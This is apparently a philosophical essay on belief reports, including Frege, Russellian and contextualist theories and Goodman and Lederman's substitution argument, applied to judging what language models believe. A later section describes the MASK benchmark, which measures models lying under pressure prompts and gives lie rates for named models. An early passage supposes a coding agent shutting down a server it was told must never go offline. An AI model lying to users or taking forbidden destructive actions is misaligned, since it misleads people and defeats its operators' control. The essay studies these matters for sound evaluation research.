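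The same difficulty affects reports about language models. An evaluator who read one of George Eliot's novels at school may think of Eliot as its author, whose face she remembers from the cover. If her report about the model's beliefs about Eliot were true only when the model thought of Eliot in exactly that way, it would almost never be true.

Frege's account is often thought to have one great advantage, which is that it saves the logic of identity. The apparent counterexamples to substitution would all involve a hidden shift in what a name refers to. Nobody rejects "If Jane has tenure, then Jane has tenure" because a speaker might mean two different Janes. Goodman and Lederman (2019), in *Sense, reference and substitution*, show that this defence fails. With the astronomer in place of Hammurabi, the Babylonian king in their own example, the argument uses three sentences:

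- A: If Hesperus is Phosphorus and the astronomer knows that Hesperus is Hesperus, then she knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus.
- B: If Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus, then Hesperus is Phosphorus.
- C: If Kripke knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus and the astronomer knows that Hesperus is Hesperus, then she knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

Sentence A is an instance of the substitution rule. A Fregean can explain its apparent falsity by a shift in reference, because "Phosphorus" refers to a planet at its first occurrence and to a sense at its second. Sentence B is true, since nobody can know a falsehood. A and B together imply C by elementary logic, but C can be false, because Kripke may know something about Venus that the astronomer does not. A shift in reference can't explain this, because every name for Venus in C comes after "knows that", so each name refers to the same sense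 throughout. A Fregean who accepts B therefore has to reject A, and so the general rule.

Fregeans can keep a restricted substitution rule that applies only when every occurrence of a name is within the scope of the same number of verbs like "believes" and "knows". Goodman and Lederman find this restricted rule reasonable, but deny that it vindicates the general one. If we ignored all other instances, even the absurd principle "If someone knows that P, then not P" would count as vindicated, because P occurs both inside and outside the knowledge claim and no instances would be left to test. They do not intend this as a refutation of Frege, but it does mean that anyone who reads belief reports opaquely needs a logic without free substitution. For example, an evaluator who keeps a log of a model's beliefs could not replace every "Mary Ann Evans" with "George Eliot", even if none of the words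 in the log were ambiguous.

### Russellians: one proposition under two guises

Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames reject premise 3. They are Russellians, who draw on Bertrand Russell's idea that a proposition can contain the object it is about. On their view, the proposition that Hesperus shines in the evening is the same as the proposition that Phosphorus shines in the evening, because each consists of Venus and the property of shining in the evening. The astronomer believes this proposition, although she would not express it with the name "Phosphorus".

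Russellians still need something to explain her behaviour, and many of them appeal to guises. A guise is a mode of presentation that is no part of the proposition believed. Salmon's analysis of belief, as Fitts (2014), in *Chalmers on the Objects of Credence*, presents it, is:

S believes p ↔ ∃x (S grasps p by means of x ∧ BEL(S, p, x))

S believes the proposition p if and only if S grasps p by some guise x and stands in the relation BEL to p and x. Fitts describes BEL as something like a disposition to assent inwardly to p when one grasps it by x.

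On this analysis, someone believes a proposition if she assents to it under at least one guise, so she lacks the belief only if she assents to it under none. When the astronomer rejects "Phosphorus shines in the evening", this shows only that she doesn't assent to the proposition under one guise. She may still believe it under another, just as someone who didn't take the bus to work may still have gone to work. The analysis also allows her to believe a proposition under one guise and its negation under another. Russellians accept this and revise the principle about rationality, so that believing both is irrational only if one believes them in the same way.

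They must also explain why premise 3 seems so obviously true. Salmon and Soames appeal to pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. If you say that a colleague is sober today, you suggest that he is drunk on other days. The suggestion may be false even though the sentence is true. Similarly, "The astronomer believes that Phosphorus shines in the evening" suggests that she would accept the sentence after "that". She wouldn't, so the report is misleading, and we mistake it for a false one.

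People usually admit that the colleague is sober once someone points out the difference between what a sentence means and what it suggests. They are much less willing to concede the point about belief reports. Gray notes that even philosophers practised in drawing this distinction often can't hear the supposedly true reading. David Braun, himself a Russellian, doubts that ordinary speakers convey information about guises at all. He traces our reaction to belief reports to the simple sentences "Hesperus shines in the evening" and "Phosphorus shines in the evening", which convey different things even without a belief verb. There is some evidence that names can matter in this way. Gray contrasts "Zimmerman left Minnesota but Dylan arrived in New York" with a version that swaps the names, which sounds wrong even to people who know that Zimmerman and Dylan are the same man.

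On Salmon's analysis, if the invented model believes, under the guise it associates with "George Eliot", that the novelist was born in Warwickshire, then "The model believes that Mary Ann Evans was born in Warwickshire" is also true. The 58 percent of yeses under her birth name concerns another guise and cannot make the report false. But the report is a poor guide to how the model will answer questions that use that name. To predict its answers, an evaluator has to specify the guise, which the report leaves out.

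The guise that a Russellian report leaves out can also matter when we judge what a model has done. Suppose a company tells a coding agent that its billing server must never go offline. The agent later shuts down a machine it has seen only as a number in a list, and that machine is the billing server. A Russellian can truly report that the agent believed the machine it shut down must never go offline. Most people would take that report to mean the agent knowingly disobeyed. To judge whether it did, they need to know whether it connected the number with the billing server.

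### Sets of possible worlds

We can also understand propositions as sets of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. The proposition that the pharmacy opens on Sundays is the set of worlds in which it does. This is convenient for probability. For example, every world in which the pharmacy opens on both Saturdays and Sundays is one in which it opens on Sundays, so it can't be more probable that it opens on both days than that it opens on Sundays.

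Identities are a problem for this approach. Kripke argued that proper names are rigid designators, which pick out the same object in every possible world. When we say that Jupiter might never have formed, we are talking about Jupiter even in worlds where it doesn't exist. "The number of planets" isn't rigid, because there could have been more or fewer planets. If "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both rigidly designate Venus, they pick out the same object in every possible world. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" then expresses the same proposition as "Hesperus is Hesperus", so the astronomer believed that Hesperus is Phosphorus before anyone discovered it. The two sentences about George Eliot's birthplace also express the same proposition.

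One repair, suggested by Robert Stalnaker's work, is to treat the astronomer's ignorance as ignorance about words. She hasn't ruled out worlds in which the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" belong to different bodies. The repair would not help with Fred in the hall of mirrors, who has no names for the balls. It suits a model trained only on text better, since everything such a model has learned about George Eliot came from words.

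### Frege cases for credence

Chalmers thinks degrees of belief make the puzzle harder to dismiss. He argues against referentialism, the view that the object and the property a belief is about completely determine the proposition believed. Russellians hold this view, and so do those who treat propositions as sets of possible worlds and names as rigid.

One of his examples uses the characters of *The Strange Case of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*. The lawyer Utterson knows that Jekyll has a certain property P, and that 1 in 10 people with P have schizophrenia. He also knows that among people who have both P and another property Q, the figure is 9 in 10. He has no idea whether Jekyll has Q. His credences are:

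Pr(Jekyll has schizophrenia) = 0.1

Pr(Jekyll has schizophrenia | Jekyll has Q) = 0.9

The vertical bar means "given that". According to Bayesianism, the standard theory of rational credence, someone who learns evidence should adopt the credence they previously had given that evidence. Utterson now sees that Hyde has Q. Jekyll is Hyde, so for a referentialist "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" express the same proposition, and Utterson has just learned it. Together, the two theories imply that he should raise his credence that Jekyll has schizophrenia from 0.1 to 0.9, which is absurd because he has no reason to connect Jekyll with Hyde.

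Another example shows Bayesian reasoning working well as long as we keep the names apart. In the 1980s someone signing as Wanda Tinasky wrote a series of witty letters to newspapers in northern California. Many readers suspected the novelist Thomas Pynchon, until the scholar Don Foster compared texts and concluded that the writer was a little-known poet, Tom Hawkins. Chalmers simplifies the case by supposing that Foster began with a credence of 0.5 in each candidate, and that the textual evidence had a probability of 0.99 if Tinasky was Hawkins and 0.01 if not. Foster's new credence in Hawkins should be:

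(0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

If Tinasky was Hawkins, a referentialist has to say that "Tinasky is Hawkins" expresses the same proposition as "Tinasky is Tinasky". On that view, Foster's credence in the proposition was 1 from the start, so no evidence could have raised it. The referentialist can't solve this by saying that an ideally rational thinker would already know every true identity, because even a flawless logician would have to read the letters to find out who Tinasky was.

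Fitts defends referentialism by bringing in guises. Suppose the invented model has a credence of 0.95 that the novelist was born in Warwickshire when it thinks of her as George Eliot, and 0.55 when it thinks of her as Mary Ann Evans. (These numbers are stipulated, and do not come from its answers.) A credence function assigns one number to each input, so if the input is just the proposition p, it can't assign both. It can if each input is a pair of a guise and a proposition:

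Pr(g₁, p) = 0.95 and Pr(g₂, p) = 0.55

The same change keeps "Hyde has Q" separate from "Jekyll has Q", so Utterson no longer has to raise his credence.

Chalmers anticipated this move and replied that it gives up referentialism. If credences attach to pairs that include guises, then these pairs are the objects of credence. Belief and credence surely have the same objects, so the objects of belief must include guises too. Fitts agrees that they have the same objects, but denies that these objects must be the inputs to the mathematical function. The model's two credences can be attitudes to one proposition, even if we need the guise to tell them apart.

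Chalmers also objects that pairs lack the useful structure of sets. He keeps sets of possibilities but assigns them to sentences differently. He asks what Foster should conclude on learning that a given world, described in full without ordinary names, is the actual one. If the letters in that world came from Pynchon, Foster should conclude that Tinasky was not Hawkins. "Tinasky is Hawkins" is false there and "Tinasky is Tinasky" is true, so the two sentences get different sets. Fitts replies that a referentialist can attach similar sets to guises, and that the rules of probability can in any case apply to sentences or pairs.

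Fitts concludes that credences do not advance the debate, and this seems right about the nature of propositions. Chalmers himself accepts that the dispute over what to call an "object of credence" is partly terminological. But on either view, anyone who measures a model's credences should record which name or description each estimate came from. A single number for the proposition that George Eliot was born in Warwickshire may be an average over ways of thinking of her, and the model might never use that average.

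### Do a model's names present anything?

We have assumed so far that the names in the model's answers refer to a real woman, but some researchers deny that a language model's words refer to anything. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It might imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly, but they argue that it would not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and can't connect the word to actual coconuts.

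Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that reference requires less than this. He imagines Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that Obama was not born in the United States. The one thing she has heard about him is false, so no description in her mind identifies him. Yet when she asks who Obama is, she is asking about him. On Kripke's causal theory, the name as she uses it refers to Obama because a chain of speakers links her use to the occasion when he received the name. A language model's training data consists largely of text by people who belong to such chains, and Koch thinks the model can inherit reference from them.

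Kripke added that each new speaker must intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they got it from. If you hear of Napoleon and give the name to your pet aardvark, you start a new chain. Koch assumes for the sake of argument that language models have no mental states, so they can't have this intention. He replies that the intention matters because it keeps the reference the same from one speaker to the next, and that a language model's design also keeps it the same, because developers build the model to use words as its training texts do.

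Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes the claim that models apply words "in just the same way" as the people who wrote those texts. It isn't obvious that people learn words, as models do, from statistics about which words occur together. Some of the writers were describing things they could see, or apologising or warning, and a model may be unable to do any of these. These differences are real, but it isn't clear how much they weaken Koch's argument, since the name "George Eliot" could keep its reference in a model that can't see or apologise. Green leaves open whether "largely the same way" would be enough for the argument, because he thinks there is an easier route to its conclusion.

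Green's argument relies on J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is producing words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green could utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. His words would still mean that the dog barks, and someone could check whether they were true. If dust settled in the shape of the same letters, it would not form words, because grammar played no part in producing the pattern. Language models are clearly sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they produce real words with their usual meanings. A name with two bearers in the training data, such as the philosopher Aristotle and the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis, would be ambiguous in the output, as it is for us.

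Neither argument shows that a model has modes of presentation. If Koch is right, the chains behind "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" lead to the same woman, so inherited reference can't explain why the model answers differently when the name changes. Green's Swahili example shows the gap between what a word refers to and what its speaker thinks more clearly, because the speaker's word refers to dogs although he has no idea that it does. Green's argument covers more words than Koch's, but it tells us less about what, if anything, the speaker is thinking.

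Bender and colleagues go further than the octopus example and argue that model outputs have no meaning, because no communicative intent lies behind them. Green answers that this confuses what a speaker means with what words mean. If Bender and colleagues were right, the invented model's yes would not be assent to anything, and an evaluator could not use disquotation to infer a belief from it. The evaluator would need other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or what it does when it controls other software. Modes of presentation would still be possible, because Fred has two for a red ball without using words. Whether the model has one for George Eliot depends less on whether its words have meaning than on what it can do with information about her, such as recognising her in a prompt that mentions only the author of *Middlemarch*.

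## How the evaluator's context can change what a report says

In a story by Kripke, a Frenchman called Pierre grows up hearing about a beautiful city called Londres and sincerely says, "Londres est jolie." Later he moves to London, learns English there, dislikes what he sees and sincerely says, "London is not pretty." He never realises that Londres and London are the same city. Gray points out that the report "Pierre thinks that London is pretty" can sound right or wrong depending on the topic of conversation. It sounds right in a list of Pierre's opinions about capital cities, next to his views on Paris and Madrid, but wrong in a discussion of how he likes his new home.

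Pierre's state of mind and the words of the report are the same in both conversations. Contextualists take such cases as evidence that the content of a belief report depends partly on the conversation.

### One caption and three evaluators

Suppose a curator at a museum in Kent asks the invented model to mark George Eliot's birthplace on a map, and it marks a spot in Warwickshire. Later in the same conversation, she asks for a caption for a portrait labelled "Mary Ann Evans" and adds that the museum would love to show another local woman. The model writes that Mary Ann Evans was born in Kent.

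Suppose we also know how the model arrived at these answers. Its weights store information about the novelist, including her birthplace, under her pen name but nothing under her birth name, which fits the nearly even split in its answers to questions that use her birth name. When the model processed the label on the portrait, it created a separate record for the woman pictured, guessed that she came from Kent and never connected her with George Eliot.

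Three people read the log of this conversation. Each considers the sentence "The model believes that Mary Ann Evans was born in Warwickshire."

- A user is planning a trip to the novelist's birthplace with a friend who calls her Mary Ann Evans. He has seen the map and wants to pass on the model's answer.
- An auditor wants to know whether the caption was a lie, so she asks whether the model believed something else when it wrote "Kent".
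- A researcher wants to find and edit the birthplace that the weights store under the name "Mary Ann Evans". She doesn't know that they store none.

On Salmon's Russellian analysis, the sentence is true for all three, because the model believes the proposition under at least one guise. Contextualists say it is true in the user's conversation and false in the auditor's. The researcher's case is harder, and contextualists treat it in different ways.

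### An unspoken mode of presentation

Crimmins and Perry (1989), in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, begin with Mark Twain's novel *The Prince and the Pauper*. Prince Edward Tudor is wandering in rags when he meets Miles Hendon, who takes him for a mad pauper. To explain why Miles doesn't bow, a reader might say, "Miles did not believe that he was of royal blood." The reader might also say that Miles believed Edward Tudor was of royal blood, since Miles knew who the prince was. Crimmins and Perry hold that both reports are true, although "he" and "Edward Tudor" stand for the same boy and the two reports concern the same proposition.

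On their theory a belief is a concrete thing in a particular mind, and notions are among its parts. A notion is a mental item that stands for an individual. It belongs to one thinker, as a headache does. Miles has an old notion of the prince and a new one, which he formed when he saw a mob attacking a ragged boy. When we report his beliefs, we refer to one of these notions without using any word for it. For a report that involves a single notion n, the truth condition is:

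"S believes that p" is true ↔ ∃b [B(S, b, t) ∧ Content(b, t) = p ∧ Responsible(n, r, b)]

In words, S has a belief b at time t, the content of b is p, and the notion n supplies the individual who fills the role r in that content. In the report about Mary Ann Evans, r is the role of the person born in Warwickshire. The conversation fixes n, so a belief that involves a different notion doesn't make the report true, whereas Salmon's analysis requires only some guise or other.

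We often leave part of what we say unspoken. "It's raining" is about a place, but no word in the sentence names one. If you are on the phone to a friend in Kansas City, it may be about Kansas City. Crimmins and Perry call the unspoken part an unarticulated constituent. A change of wording can change this part without naming it. Suppose a Californian phones London when it is morning in California and evening in London. If she says "It's exactly 11 a.m.", the listener will assume she means Californian time. If she names an evening hour instead, the listener will assume London time. In the same way, a speaker who switches from "George Eliot" to "Mary Ann Evans" can direct hearers to a different notion, although both names refer to the same woman.

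The user is talking about the notion that led the model to mark the map, so his report is true. The auditor is concerned with the notion behind the caption. The model's belief about Warwickshire doesn't involve that notion, so the report is false in her conversation.

The researcher is trying to talk about a notion that doesn't exist. Crimmins and Perry discuss a similar case, in which someone who doesn't realise that a man facing a distant building is blind says of him, "He believes that that building is far away." We would naturally answer, "He doesn't believe that," and this seems true. But if the speaker failed to refer to any notion, it is hard to say what claim we have denied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in the most plausible version of the theory, a speaker refers to a type of notion instead of a particular one. The researcher's sentence would then mean that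 the model has a belief involving a stored notion tied to the name "Mary Ann Evans", which is false.

### Reports as translations

Many philosophers distrust unarticulated constituents because they make it too easy to count something as part of what a sentence says. In the right setting, someone could use "2 + 2 = 4" to let a friend know that she is going to the shops, but the sentence doesn't say that. To separate what a sentence says from what people use it to communicate, we could require every part of what it says to correspond to something in its grammar. Mark Richard's 1990 theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meets this requirement by treating the verb "believes" as context-sensitive, so that it stands for different relations in different conversations.

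For Richard, the words after "that" have to translate one of the believer's own representations. They determine a structure of pairs, each consisting of an expression and the thing it stands for. For our report the pairs are:

⟨"Mary Ann Evans", the novelist⟩ and ⟨"was born in Warwickshire", the property of being born there⟩

The model's thought has a structure similar to the report's, with internal representations in place of English words. A correlation function maps the pairs in the report onto pairs in the thought, and the conversation limits which mappings are acceptable. The report is true if an acceptable mapping takes it to a thought the model has.

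In the user's conversation, "Mary Ann Evans" can translate any representation of the novelist, so the report is true. The auditor accepts the name only as a translation of the representation behind the caption, and the researcher accepts it only as a translation of a stored representation with that name. No representation that meets either requirement is part of a thought about Warwickshire, so the report is false for both. The researcher's case poses no special difficulty, because on Richard's theory a report that matches nothing in the believer is false.

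The theory has more trouble with an evaluator who reports on one believer while thinking it is two. Suppose a company runs the same model as a help-desk assistant and as a tutor, and an evaluator thinks they are different models. She wants "George Eliot" to translate one kind of representation when she talks about the assistant and another kind when she talks about the tutor. There is only one model, so both restrictions apply to it, and no mapping can satisfy both. On the theory, every report she makes with that name is therefore false, even "The tutor believes that George Eliot is George Eliot." Richard replied that a report made in such a conversation is true if it is true on every way of resolving the conflict. Michael Nelson objected that some reports that seem true are still false on this view.

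### Reports as answers

Both theories assume that each true report corresponds to some particular representation in the believer. Jones (2008), in *How we ascribe beliefs to others*, rejects this assumption, though he thinks nearly every theory of belief reports makes a version of it. He treats a report as an answer to an audience's question. In his view, whether the report is true depends on what the believer is disposed to do, say, think and feel, and also on the audience's interests and existing assumptions.

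Interests and assumptions can vary separately. The user's friend wants to know where to go, and he assumes that Mary Ann Evans wrote the novels. If he thought she was a cousin of the novelist and wanted to see the cousin's birthplace, the same sentence would mislead him about how the model would answer his question. The auditor wants to know what the model took to be true of the woman in the portrait. If the model would also have sent the curator to the Kent archives for more about her, the right answer to the auditor's question is that the model did not believe she was born in Warwickshire.

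This account fits the researcher's question less well, because she is asking about the weights and Jones makes no appeal to inner representations. He could call the report false because the birth name alone does not reliably lead the model to Warwickshire. But if the weights did contain a record under that name, and it never affected anything the model did, the researcher would have found what she was looking for and the report would still be false on Jones's account. Herrmann and Levinstein might accept that result, since they count a representation as belief-like only if the model uses it.

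(Stephen Stich gave the audience yet another role, by letting the conversation decide how similar the believer's state must be to the speaker's own.)

### Building context into possible worlds

If propositions are sets of possible worlds and names are rigid, the two sentences about the novelist's birthplace express the same proposition. In *Doxastic Semantics and Ways of Believing*, Stern accepts this result but still allows one belief report to be true and the other false.

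On the usual possible-worlds account, a person's beliefs rule out some worlds and leave others open. She believes a proposition if it is true in every open world. Stern lets the set of open worlds depend on a way of believing, and lets the way of believing depend on the conversation and on the sentence after "that". Leaving out some of his formal detail, his rule for a conversation c is:

"S believes that φ" is true in c ↔ φ is true in every world open to S under the way of believing W(c, φ)

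The user's conversation supplies the way of believing behind the map, and the novelist was born in Warwickshire in every world this leaves open. The auditor's conversation supplies the way of believing behind the caption, which leaves open only worlds where she was born in Kent. The model therefore believes the proposition in one way but not the other. In the researcher's case, we could say that the birth name leaves both kinds of world open, so the report is false. Stern also mentions a variant in which some conversations supply no way of believing for a given sentence, and the researcher's report would then at least not be true.

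The rule also covers cases that don't involve two names for a person. In Stern's example, Max believes that Goldbach's conjecture is true because Philip, a mathematical genius, told him so. Max doesn't know what the conjecture is, and he doesn't believe that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. On a common view of truth, calling the conjecture true just means asserting that claim about even numbers. The two sentences then express the same proposition, but Max believes it only when it is put as "Goldbach's conjecture is true."

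Stern's semantics has drawbacks. Because names are rigid, "George Eliot is not Mary Ann Evans" is true in no possible world, so a report that the model believes this sentence will be false even if the model outputs it in every conversation. A report that the model believes the two are the same woman will be true whatever the model outputs. Stern leaves these cases to pragmatics, as Salmon and Soames do. Unless we add a rule to prevent it, someone can also believe that P and Q without believing that P, because the longer sentence may bring in a different way of believing. Crimmins and Perry had predicted that a view like theirs would leave little interesting logic of belief. Stern shows that extra constraints can restore quite a lot of it, but an evaluator who keeps a log of a model's beliefs would have to choose constraints before drawing inferences from several entries.

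The table gives the truth value of "The model believes that Mary Ann Evans was born in Warwickshire" in each conversation.

| Theory | User | Auditor | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon and Soames | True | True but misleading | True but misleading |
| Crimmins and Perry | True | False | No claim, or false if she refers to a type of notion |
| Richard | True | False | False |
| Jones | True | False | False, if the birth name doesn't reliably lead to Warwickshire |
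| Stern | True | False | False, or at least not true |

### Do speakers know which mode they mean?

Stephen Schiffer objected that speakers have no idea which mode of presentation they are supposed to be talking about. If the user refers to a notion in the model, he must presumably intend to refer to it. But he has probably never wondered how the model represents novelists. If his friend asked which notion he meant, he wouldn't understand the question. By contrast, anyone who says "It's raining" can say where.

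Crimmins and Perry admit that we have no very direct way to specify notions. They think this is because it is almost always obvious which notion a speaker means. When it isn't, we can specify the notion indirectly. We can say that Miles thinks Edward is a peasant "in the way related to the boy in front of him", describe what led Miles to form the belief, or mention how he would express it. Similarly, the user could say that he means whatever led the model to mark the map. This seems no different from a mechanic talking about whatever is making the noise in an engine without knowing what it is.

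That reply works for the user and the auditor, who can point to a map and a caption. It is less helpful to an evaluator who has only a list of percentages, because no single act of the model identifies the notion she means. The objection doesn't apply to Jones's account, since speakers usually know which question they are answering.

The Russellians face a similar problem. We normally work out what someone is suggesting by starting from what her words literally say. So if Salmon and Soames are right that belief reports suggest more than they say, speakers must realise at some level that they are not saying everything they mean. It is hard to believe that ordinary speakers realise this, and Schiffer made roughly the same objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Russellians could reply that people may fail to separate what someone believes from how she believes it,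 and so convey both without noticing. A contextualist could use the same idea to explain why speakers refer to modes of presentation without being able to say so.

### Sentences without belief verbs

Jennifer Saul introduced examples like the sentence about Zimmerman leaving Minnesota and Dylan arriving in New York, which sounds wrong if we swap the names. The sentence has no belief verb, so the theories above have no place in it for a mode of presentation. If the swapped version is true and we mistake it for false, perhaps we make the same mistake about belief reports, and contextualism is unnecessary.

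One reply is that the resistance is more robust in belief reports. As Smith's case showed, people who know that Zimmerman is Dylan still distinguish between the two reports of her beliefs, but no longer between the simple sentences "Dylan is a musician" and "Zimmerman is a musician". Gray also asks how far examples like Saul's depend on their story, on the contrast between their two halves, and on the use of a second name where a pronoun would do, none of which is needed in a belief report.

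Another reply is that the report "Pierre thinks London is pretty" changes from acceptable to unacceptable without any swap of names. Saul's examples may show that the associations of names affect our judgements, but those associations can't explain a difference between two uses of the same sentence.

### Does only what is conveyed change?

Salmon and Soames can explain Pierre's case without contextualism. On their view, the report about London is true in both conversations, but when the topic is his new home, it also falsely suggests that he would call the place pretty in English. This theory is simpler because the truth of a report never depends on who makes it or why.

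On a common definition, a liar states something that she believes to be false and intends her audience to accept it. On the Russellian view, the model believed that Mary Ann Evans was born in Warwickshire and presumably, under the same guise, that she was not born in Kent. The caption therefore meets the first part of the definition, which is awkward for the auditor because the model did not know that it was writing about George Eliot. To avoid calling this a lie, a Russellian can require liars to disbelieve what they say in the same way in which they say it. Russellians have already made this kind of change to the principle that it is irrational to believe a proposition and its negation.

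With that change, the auditor needs the same evidence on either view. She must find out what the model took to be true of the woman in the portrait, and the map doesn't help unless the model connected the two women. She and a contextualist colleague would disagree only about whether the bare report is true.

Schiffer raised a further problem, about beliefs concerning other people's beliefs. Suppose the auditor thinks the model believes that George Eliot was born in Warwickshire, but thinks it does not believe that Mary Ann Evans was. On the Russellian view, swapping one name for the other doesn't change what she believes about the model, so she believes a proposition and its negation. The ancient astronomer could do the same and still be rational, because she didn't know that her two names stood for one planet. But the auditor seems rational even though she knows that both names belong to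 one woman. Salmon and Braun have both published replies. Contextualists don't need one, because on their view the auditor's two beliefs about the model don't conflict.

### What the evaluator cannot change

None of these theories implies that a model's states depend on the evaluator. When the topic of a phone call moves from Kansas City to Berkeley, "It's raining" may go from true to false, but the change of topic doesn't affect the weather. Crimmins and Perry also mention velocity, which we can state only relative to something we treat as stationary. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and choosing one description over the other changes nothing about the passenger.

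A theory that Goodman and Lederman published in 2021 makes the separation especially clear. As Stern presents it, a believer has a belief box, which is a set of mental sentences that she accepts. A conversation supplies a perspective, which is a set of mental sentences that count for its purposes. A report is true if some mental sentence has the same content as the words after "that" and belongs to both sets:

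"S believes that φ" is true in c ↔ some sentence χ with the same content as φ is in both Perspective(c) and Box(S)

Only the perspective depends on the conversation. An evaluator can change which of the model's sentences count, but she can't add a sentence to the box. No conversation would make it true that the museum's model believes the novelist was born in Yorkshire, because the model doesn't accept any sentence with that content.

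The user and the auditor can therefore settle their apparent disagreement by being more specific. The user can say that the model placed the novelist's birth in Warwickshire when it drew the map, and the auditor can say that the model did not think of the woman in the portrait as born there. Each can accept the other's claim. If they still disagree after spelling out their claims, at least one of them is wrong about the model.

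### Lying and the MASK benchmark

Researchers face the auditor's problem on a large scale when they measure how often models lie. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define lying as making a statement that differs from what the speaker believes, with the intent of causing someone to believe the statement. This separates honesty from accuracy, since a model that states a false belief it holds is still honest. They write each scenario so that a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, for example in a press statement or a grant proposal, but they don't test for intent.

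The benchmark contains 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". The experimenters first give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic task that creates a reason to say something false. They then ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions. A second language model reads each reply and records which answer, if any, the first model commits to. "Some people say" doesn't count as a commitment. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show a lack of knowledge, the model has "no belief" about the proposition and can't be lying about it. Otherwise, a program compares the belief with the statement made under pressure.

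Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Of the ten leading models they listed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on the smallest share of examples (26.6 percent) and Grok 2 on the largest (63 percent). Newer models have since replaced all ten, but *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (December 2025) still used their benchmark.

The wording of the neutral questions could alter a verdict. For most of the benchmark, a language model wrote the proposition from the pressure prompt, then wrote the neutral questions from the proposition. If someone turned the museum conversation into an example, the pressure prompt would use the name "Mary Ann Evans", but a writer who recognised her might well use her more famous name in the proposition and the questions.

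We can estimate the effect from the invented percentages if we treat the three direct answers as independent samples and ignore the indirect questions. With "George Eliot" in the questions, the model answers yes all three times with probability 0.96³, or about 0.88. The experimenters would then record a belief that contradicts the caption and count the caption as a lie. With "Mary Ann Evans", the probability of three yeses is 0.58³, or about 0.20. The answers would conflict about 73 percent of the time, so the experimenters would usually conclude that the model had no belief. In the remaining 7 percent of cases, the model would answer no three times, and they would count the caption as honest.

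The name in the question is part of the prompt, so the difference between 0.88 and 0.20 reflects a difference in the model's behavior. The evaluator's context matters for deciding which set of answers bears on whether the model lied. The auditor wants to know how the model represented the woman when it wrote the caption, so the questions should describe her as the pressure prompt did. Even then, the questions go to a fresh instance that has not seen the portrait and may represent the woman differently. Ren and colleagues partly guard against this problem by excluding pressure prompts that might change the model's beliefs, such as those that claim new evidence.

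In one category of examples, the experimenters ask no neutral questions. The prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The experimenters assume the model believes these facts. That is reasonable if the model treats them as information, but it might only be accepting them for the sake of a role, as a barrister accepts her client's innocence.

Some evidence suggests that the verdicts usually reflect more than the wording of the questions. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, their final verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4 percent of the time. The hand-labelling checks only how the judge read the replies, so it would not reveal a mismatch between the name in the neutral questions and the name in the pressure prompt. The experimenters also asked GPT-4o whether its answer to a pressure prompt had been honest, in words meant to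 release it from its role. Leaving out evasive answers, its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6 percent of cases.

The results also depend on the evaluator's question. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent of examples when measured on a single attempt, and in 63 percent when the measure was whether it lied at least once in ten attempts at the same prompt. The standard for belief also affects comparisons between models. Models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores, but smaller models more often had "no belief" and so had fewer chances to lie. The relationship weakened when the experimenters left out the "no belief" examples.

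## Describing a model's beliefs with concepts it may not have

An evaluator has to report a model's beliefs in her own words, which express her own concepts. When she writes that a model believes a drug is safe, she uses "safe" as she understands it, and her understanding draws on what she knows about doses, side effects and clinical trials. If the model associates little of this with the word, her report may misdescribe what the model believes, even if the model wrote "the drug is safe". Philosophers first discussed this problem in relation to animals, which have no words to compare with ours.

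### Malcolm's dog

Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see this and barks up at the oak. People watching say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak." Malcolm took such remarks to show that dogs have thoughts. Davidson, who retells the story in his essay "Rational Animals", doubted that we are entitled to make them.

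One of his reasons is that nothing the dog does favours one description of the tree over another. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, we could report that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, or that it thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. On an opaque reading, one report could be true and the other false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* notes that we could equally well replace "the cat" with "the small furry object". Some philosophers reply that careful experiments on what an animal can tell apart would narrow the choice, especially if we also stipulated what the words in our reports mean.

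Davidson's other reason concerns the concept of a tree. We can set the argument out as follows.

1. The report is true only if the dog has a belief about a tree.
2. A belief is about a tree only if the believer has many general beliefs about trees, for example that they grow, need water and can burn.
3. Only speech could give us adequate grounds for attributing these general beliefs.
4. The dog does not speak.
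5. Therefore, we have no adequate grounds for the report.

Premise 2 expresses holism about belief, the view that what a belief is about depends on the believer's other beliefs. Davidson did not think there was a fixed list of beliefs that everyone who thinks about trees must have. He thought that one mistake matters little, but that too many make it unclear what someone is thinking about. *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich, 1979) quotes a passage in which Davidson asks whether some ancient people really believed that the earth was flat. If they had no idea that it was a large, cool body circling a hot star, it is not certain that they were thinking about this earth.

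Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two people share all their background beliefs on any subject, so holism seems to imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing. This is a serious problem for a holist who requires identical backgrounds. Davidson requires only a large number of mostly true beliefs, and a child and a botanist might both have enough about trees. However, his version is vague about how many beliefs are enough.

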